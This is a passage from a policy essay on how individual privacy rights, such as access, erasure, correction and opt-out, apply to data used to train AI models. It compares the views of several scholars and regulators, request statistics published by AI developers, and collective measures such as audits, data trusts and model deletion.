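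Moerel also dislikes opt-out lists, because they make individuals do the work and developers may assume they can use the data of everyone who hasn't registered. She would have developers anonymise private people's data as far as possible before training, and block answers about them on request. For public figures, she would apply rights only to a model's answers. She compares this with search engines. The EU Court of Justice applies the restrictions on sensitive data to them when someone asks for a result to be removed, not when they first collect the page.

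Some of her technical premises are weaker now. She expects sending the developer a copy of a document will rarely help, because the training text seldom preserves the document intact. But a developer can search for one distinctive sentence, as the tools for open datasets show. She also drew on the Hamburg authority's view that language models contain no personal data, a view the authority has since abandoned.

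A more serious problem is that a right over a model's answers helps Orla only after the model has produced a bad one and she has found out about it. By then her employer may have read that she caused a crash. The ICO replied to the industry that filters may not be enough, because they leave the data in the model. It said developers need ways to handle requests about both the training data and the model. Someone may also object to their data being used at all, whatever the model later produces, as many NHS patients presumably did when they opted out of research.

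CIPL's own example shows another drawback. If a man called John Smith objects, some organisations block data on every John Smith so that they don't have to work out which one he is. If a developer did this for Daniel Walsh, one of 200 people in the dataset with that name, his request would also stop answers about the other 199. The developer would learn less about Daniel, but it would impose his choice on the others.

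In *The Hypocrisy of Data Governance*, Shafiq, Figueira and colleagues argue that technology companies boast to advertisers and customers about how well they control data, but call the same control difficult or impossible when someone tries to hold them accountable. Their argument is a good reason to ask for evidence before accepting that a request is impossible. It doesn't prove that any particular request is feasible, since following a customer's account is much easier than finding a stranger in scraped text.

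### Duties before training starts

CERRE agrees with the industry that the right to erasure fits trained models badly, but draws a different conclusion. Erasure depends on finding a record and removing it, which does not work once training has spread the record's effect across the model's parameters.

CERRE distinguishes removal, which takes Orla's page out of the dataset, from suppression, which stops the model from repeating what the page reported, for example through a filter or further training. A model retrained without the page can still output guesses about Orla, and a filtered model still holds the data. Because no remedy applied after training reliably achieves what the right to erasure promises, CERRE would protect people mostly by choosing and cleaning data before training.

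According to CERRE, removing a record before training is almost free, but retraining a leading model can cost millions of dollars in computing alone. The cost of a filter falls in between. CERRE therefore proposes ordering retraining only as a last resort and otherwise accepting measures that give comparable protection. It cites as precedent the EU Court of Justice's 2014 decision on search engines, which accepted removing particular links from search results as a form of erasure.

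The comparison with search engines only partly works, because a search engine can reliably drop a link, but a chatbot can repeat the same false claim in endless different wordings. Removing a record costs little only after someone has found it, and for a man with a common name like Daniel Walsh, finding it costs more than removing it. Retraining costs less per person if the developer saves up requests. If a new model costs $5 million and the developer uses it to carry out 10,000 requests, each request costs $500, or less if the developer was going to train a new model anyway.

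The main weakness of relying on design duties is that nobody may notice when they fail. Suppose a dataset mentions 100 million private people and the developer's software removes the names of 99% of them. The names of one million people remain, and the developer doesn't know who they are. Some of those people will eventually discover the failure and need someone to contact about it.

CERRE wants to keep individual rights. It thinks the prospect of erasure requests should push developers towards safer designs, and it wants people to keep the right of access so they can challenge AI systems. It also points out that small companies often build on another company's model and lack the technical capacity to remove anything from it. Design duties would therefore do the most good if they fell on the company that trained the model.

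### When other people's data is enough

All three of these views assume that Orla's privacy depends mainly on what happens to data about Orla. Several scholars dispute that.

In *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* (2023), the American law professor Solove gives three reasons why rights should play only a supporting role. People would have to use them with hundreds or thousands of organisations, and keep doing so because the data changes. They also can't judge the risks well, since the benefit of sharing something is immediate while the harm is uncertain and may grow. A photo reveals more today than when its owner posted it, because software has become better at recognising people and places. And one person's choice affects others, as when someone who shares her genetic data also reveals some of her relatives'.

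Solove would rely more on duties that apply whether or not anyone complains, such as a duty to keep accurate records. According to *The Doomed Quest for Individual Privacy* (The Regulatory Review, 2023), he sees the right to correction as an occasional backstop.

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) argue in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* that the few people who disclose something can determine what a company is able to infer about everyone else. They call this the "tyranny of the minority". In their example, the American retailer Target wanted to know which customers were pregnant. Its analysts found what was distinctive about the purchases of the few women who had joined its baby shower registry, then looked for the same pattern in everyone else's shopping. Target could therefore identify a customer as likely to be pregnant even if she had deliberately told it nothing.

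Privacy law mostly governs the relation between a person and the company that collects her data, which Viljoen (2021) calls "vertical" in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*. She argues that much of the value and harm comes from horizontal relations, in which companies use data about some people to classify others who resemble them. In her example, an employer could learn from a fertility app that one of its users, Amy, is pregnant. It could also pay for a prediction that Amy is pregnant with 95% probability, based on features she shares with women known to be pregnant. Amy has the same reason to object to both, but the prediction may not depend on her app data at all.

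Restricting all data about early pregnancy would protect Amy but prevent other women from using an app they like. Viljoen thinks individual rights cannot settle such conflicts, and that people should resolve them together through democratic institutions.

California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, offers the best practical answer to Solove's first point. In *Why Individual Rights Can't Protect Privacy*, Solove (2024) criticized its newspaper advertisement telling people "The ball is in your court", arguing that this leads to blaming people for failing to protect themselves. CalPrivacy accepts in its 2025 annual report that rights are "meaningless if they're too difficult to use", and describes its work to make them easier to use and more scalable. Van Kempen and colleagues needed four minutes per request, and at that rate writing to 600 data brokers would take 40 hours. The state's deletion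 platform replaces those requests with one form.

The platform does not address inferences from other people's data, a problem that matters more for some AI systems than for others. It matters for a model that predicts accidents for an insurer, because the model classifies Orla by her resemblance to strangers. It matters less when a chatbot falsely names her as the driver, because the claim is about her specifically, and democratic control over driving data in general would not correct it.

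These scholars don't reject individual rights altogether. Barocas and Nissenbaum still see a role for consent and anonymity. Viljoen would keep individual rights over unique biometric identifiers, and rights against re-identification through data processing meant to study whole populations. The right against re-identification usefully limits data requests, because it supports letting Orla choose whether a developer links old posts to her and counts against a developer linking everybody's posts to them in case they make a request.

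### How many people make requests

Some AI developers publish counts of the requests they receive, including OpenAI in its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), Google in its *California Privacy Rights Report*, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in its transparency report.

| Developer, year and route | Access or download | Deletion | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024, users worldwide | 1,633,986 | 751,976 | 76,626 |
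| Google, 2025, account tools, US users | About 9 million | About 60.9 million | Not listed |
| Google, 2025, contacting the company, Californians | 520 | 16 | 0 |
| xAI, 2025, account tool, US users | 229,589 | Not listed | Not listed |
| xAI, 2025, contacting the company, Californians | 20 | 65 | 0 |

The rows are not directly comparable. Google's tools cover all its services, including search history, and the counts of people who contacted Google and xAI include only those who identified themselves as Californians. Still, millions of people use a right when it takes a few clicks in an account, and very few do when they have to write to the company.

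OpenAI at least partly fulfilled more than 99.9% of access requests, refused fewer than 2% of deletion requests, and took less than 72 hours on average to respond. This supports Privacy International's claim that rights can work when a company builds them in. But the figures cover OpenAI's users, and one reason it gives for refusing requests is that it could not verify the account. They provide almost no evidence about people like Orla, who wants a developer to search scraped pages.

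Even among users, few exercise these rights. If OpenAI had 300 million users in 2024 and nobody asked twice, about one in 180 requested access and one in 3,900 requested a correction. Many of the others probably did not know that they could ask, or that the model had anything wrong about them, so the low numbers do not necessarily mean that they were satisfied or indifferent.

Data brokers show a similar pattern. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King et al., 2026) collected the request counts that California requires brokers to publish. The median broker that published them received 30,265 opt-outs but only ten requests to know what it had collected. Services that send opt-outs in bulk may account for part of the gap. The paper also examined the request procedures of 250 brokers and found that 43% made it impossible to use all the rights the law grants, so low request counts partly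 reflect bad procedures.

### How little one refusal changes

Suppose the developer finds all 60 pages about Orla, each 1,000 tokens long, in a dataset of 5 trillion tokens. Removing them takes out 60,000 tokens, or one in 83 million. If a million people each had 60 different pages removed, the dataset would shrink by only 1.2%. The chatbot's grammar and knowledge of history would not noticeably change.

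Those 60 pages may, however, be the model's only source of information about Orla. Removing them could completely change its answer about her while leaving the rest of the model almost as it was. Because her share of the data is tiny, her request is pointless if she wants to influence what kind of model the developer builds, but it may work well if she wants the model to contain less information about her.

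Inferences about groups are different. An insurer wants to know how many people who have broken a wrist in a car crash will have another accident within five years. It has records on 100,000 such people, and 20% of them had one. The margin of error for that estimate, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share and n the number of records. With 100,000 records the margin is about 0.25 percentage points. If 90% of the people refuse and only 10,000 records remain, it grows to about 0.8 points. The insurer can still conclude that the risk is close to 20% and charge Orla accordingly, even if she was the first to refuse.

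Barocas and Nissenbaum make this argument without numbers, and they add the important condition that the people who stay must be representative of those who leave. If careful drivers opt out more often, the remaining records will make everyone with a broken wrist look more dangerous. Opting out could then raise Orla's premium, because the model would still be applied to her even without her record in it.

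### Who is left out

People need to know about a right before they can use it. In a noyb survey of Meta users, 27% had not heard of the company's plans to use their data for AI, and only 7% wanted it to do so. Only 39% of Facebook users remembered Meta's email about the plans. Among people over 60, 48% remembered hearing from Meta, compared with 21% of those aged 16 to 30. noyb was campaigning against Meta at the time, so an independent survey would be better evidence. noyb's estimate that 68.5 million users had not heard of the plans also looks slightly low, since 27% of the 274 million users it assumes would be 74 million.

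If only 7% of users actively want their data used in a particular way, an opt-out that few people notice is a poor measure of what the rest want. This supports Privacy International's demand for protection by default. It also supports Solove's argument, because the people who ignored Meta's email presumably get hundreds of others.

The Hamburg Data Protection Authority (2025) told people without accounts that Meta's separate objection form requires more detailed information and supporting documents. It advised people who appear in someone else's posts to ask that person to object or to delete the post. Orla would have to ask her cousin and everyone else who has posted about her. Forbrukerrådet (2025), Norway's consumer council, complained to Meta that some people had no way to keep their data out of its training.

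A person whose request fails may also be unable to sue. Gueorguieva and colleagues explain that Californians generally can't sue a data broker for ignoring their rights, except after a data breach. Otherwise, they can only report the broker to the regulator.

### Why keep individual rights

Individual rights reveal what companies are doing and help particular people whom a system has harmed, both of which general rules do badly.

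Several problems in this field were discovered only because someone asked for a copy of her data. For example, data brokers unlawfully used a requester's email address for marketing, and Apple had no tool for retrieving Siri recordings. CERRE cites research on journalists, activists and workers who use access requests to investigate how organisations treat them. It also cites *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 judgment in which the EU Court of Justice connected the right of access with people's ability to contest automated decisions.

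Individual rights can also help regulators find violations. Solove observes that regulators learn of many violations through individual complaints, while violations that don't involve rights often stay hidden. He uses this to explain why regulators concentrate too much on rights. But a regulator with a few hundred staff needs people to tell it where to look, and a person whose request has failed is well placed to do so.

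False statements about named people are the clearest case for a personal remedy. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen read in a ChatGPT answer that he had murdered his sons, he knew immediately that it was untrue, but an auditor might have taken it for an accurate report of a crime in Norway. General improvements to the model would not have been enough for him, because they could still leave the false answer about him in place. If a chatbot gave seriously false answers about only one private person in 1,000, it would still be wrong about 10,000 people out of 10 million, and each of them would need the false answer about them to stop.

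The remedy does not require retraining, and often does not require much identification. Orla can supply the false answer and the police report, and the developer can block or correct the claim. Individual rights suit large models fairly well when used this way. They suit them less well when used to get access to everything in the training data, though this is often possible. They work worst when individual opt-outs are used to decide how much personal data developers may collect from the whole web, because most people will never take part in that decision.

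### Measures that do not wait for a request

Whoever makes that decision must be able to act for people who have not made a request. The options differ in who this would be and whether the role requires linking data to individuals.

| Measure | Who acts | Does anyone have to identify people? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | A regulator or outside auditor | No, though auditors may see personal data in a sample |
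| Collective complaint or court action | A nonprofit or consumer association | Not to stop a practice, but usually to pay compensation |
| Data trust or cooperative | Trustees or members | Yes, the members, and often their data too |
| Dataset documentation | The developer | No |
| Deletion of a model | A regulator or court | No, if the whole collection was unlawful |

Audits can measure how common a problem is, while individual requests give only a rough indication. Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 random passages from a training dataset and finds 30 that connect a private person's name with a health condition. The estimated rate is 0.3%, with a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. In a dataset of a billion passages, that would be roughly 1.9 million to 4.1 million such passages. The auditor can order better filtering, or recommend it to the regulator, without identifying any of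 these people.

Ireland's regulator has tried something close to this with Meta. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI*, Meta responded to the regulator's requests by giving users longer notice and an easier objection form, and by improving its de-identification, dataset filtering and output filters. The easier form helped people who objected, but the filters could also help people who had never heard of Meta's plans and so would not have used it. The list does not show how well the filters work, so a sample like the one above would be a sensible next step.

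California's audits of data brokers begin in 2028. The brokers will hire the auditors themselves and will have to give the regulator the results only if it asks. An auditor who wants to keep a client has some reason to be lenient, so the regulator should ask for the results often and repeat some of the tests.

Collective complaints let an organisation argue for people who lack the time or knowledge to do so themselves. In June 2024, noyb complained to 11 national regulators about Meta's training plans (ABC News, *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*), and Meta paused them that month. When Meta resumed the plans in 2025, it argued that EU regulators had since affirmed its original approach (Fortune, 2025). That May, noyb sent Meta a formal demand to stop (The Brussels Times, *Meta served with 'cease and desist' notice for using Europeans' data*). Meta went ahead, and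 the Cologne court refused to stop it.

The complaints may have contributed to a delay of almost a year, during which Meta improved its safeguards, but they did not establish that it needed consent. They also concerned only one company, and Meta defended itself in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) by pointing out that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. EU law now allows approved organisations to bring representative actions and ask a court to stop a practice without naming each person it affects. If they seek compensation, somebody has to work out who was in the data, which raises the matching problem again.

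In a data trust, people pool their data or their rights over it. Independent trustees, who have a legal duty to put the members' interests first, negotiate with companies that want to use the data. A trust that held the records of most patients with a rare disease could refuse a developer, who would be unable to get the data elsewhere. But a trust would have almost no bargaining power if it represented a thousand ordinary web users, for the same reason that one person's refusal changes so little.

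Viljoen's main criticism is that trusts often represent the people who supply the data and ignore the people companies use the results on. Her example is Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, which proposed a trust for data from a "smart" neighbourhood in Toronto. The proposal bundled permission to collect data with permission to use it, and increased private control over the more sensitive data. A platform run by fishing cooperatives is a more promising example. It helps members find buyers and track where their fish is sold. The members make decisions about the platform together, and the data comes from their own work.

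Neither arrangement could do much about the newspaper's report of Orla's crash, because she can't put somebody else's article into a trust. To enforce her wishes against a developer, a trust would have to give the developer a list of its members or of the pages that concern them. Either list would be another suppression list, with the same risks.

Viljoen also suggests giving a larger role to public bodies with experience of handling data for the common good, such as census agencies and libraries, which have strict confidentiality rules and limits on how they may use their data. But NHS England is a public body too, and its Foresight project still upset doctors who thought nobody had consulted them. Public control needs a way for people to influence decisions, because otherwise officials simply make those decisions instead of companies.

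Dataset documentation requires less of everyone. The developer records where it got its data, when it collected the data, and what it filtered out. Moerel, who would not apply individual rights to training data, relies on regulators' power to demand such information and notes that the EU's AI Office can ask developers how they clean and filter their data. If the documentation listed the newspaper's site, Orla would know it was worth asking about her page, without the developer having to identify her.

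Since 2026, California has required data brokers to state when they register whether they sell or share data with developers of generative AI. This could show where some training data comes from, but only if someone checks that the brokers answer accurately. But Gueorguieva and colleagues found that only 9% of 522 registered brokers fully complied with the duty to publish their request counts. The state's register also replaced missing figures with zeros, so a broker that had reported nothing looked the same as one that had received no requests.

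Deleting an unlawfully trained model is the most drastic measure. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models also mentions deletion as a measure regulators could order, if proportionate. A deletion order doesn't require anyone to find Orla's page, because it covers everything the developer learned from the unlawful data. It also removes the developer's reason to train first and negotiate later, which a fine may not do if the model earns more than the fine.

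European regulators have so far preferred to restrict services. G'sell describes how Italy's regulator has, since 2023, temporarily restricted ChatGPT, ordered the suspension of the companion chatbot Replika and blocked the Chinese model DeepSeek. Such orders are easier to reverse than deletion if a company improves, but they apply in only one country and leave the model intact. Deleting a general chatbot because it makes mistakes about a small number of people would be excessive, since everyone else would lose a useful service. Deletion makes more sense for a model like Everalbum's, whose purpose depended on the disputed data. Even then, it works only if the developer hasn't published the model, because copies that other people have downloaded will keep running.
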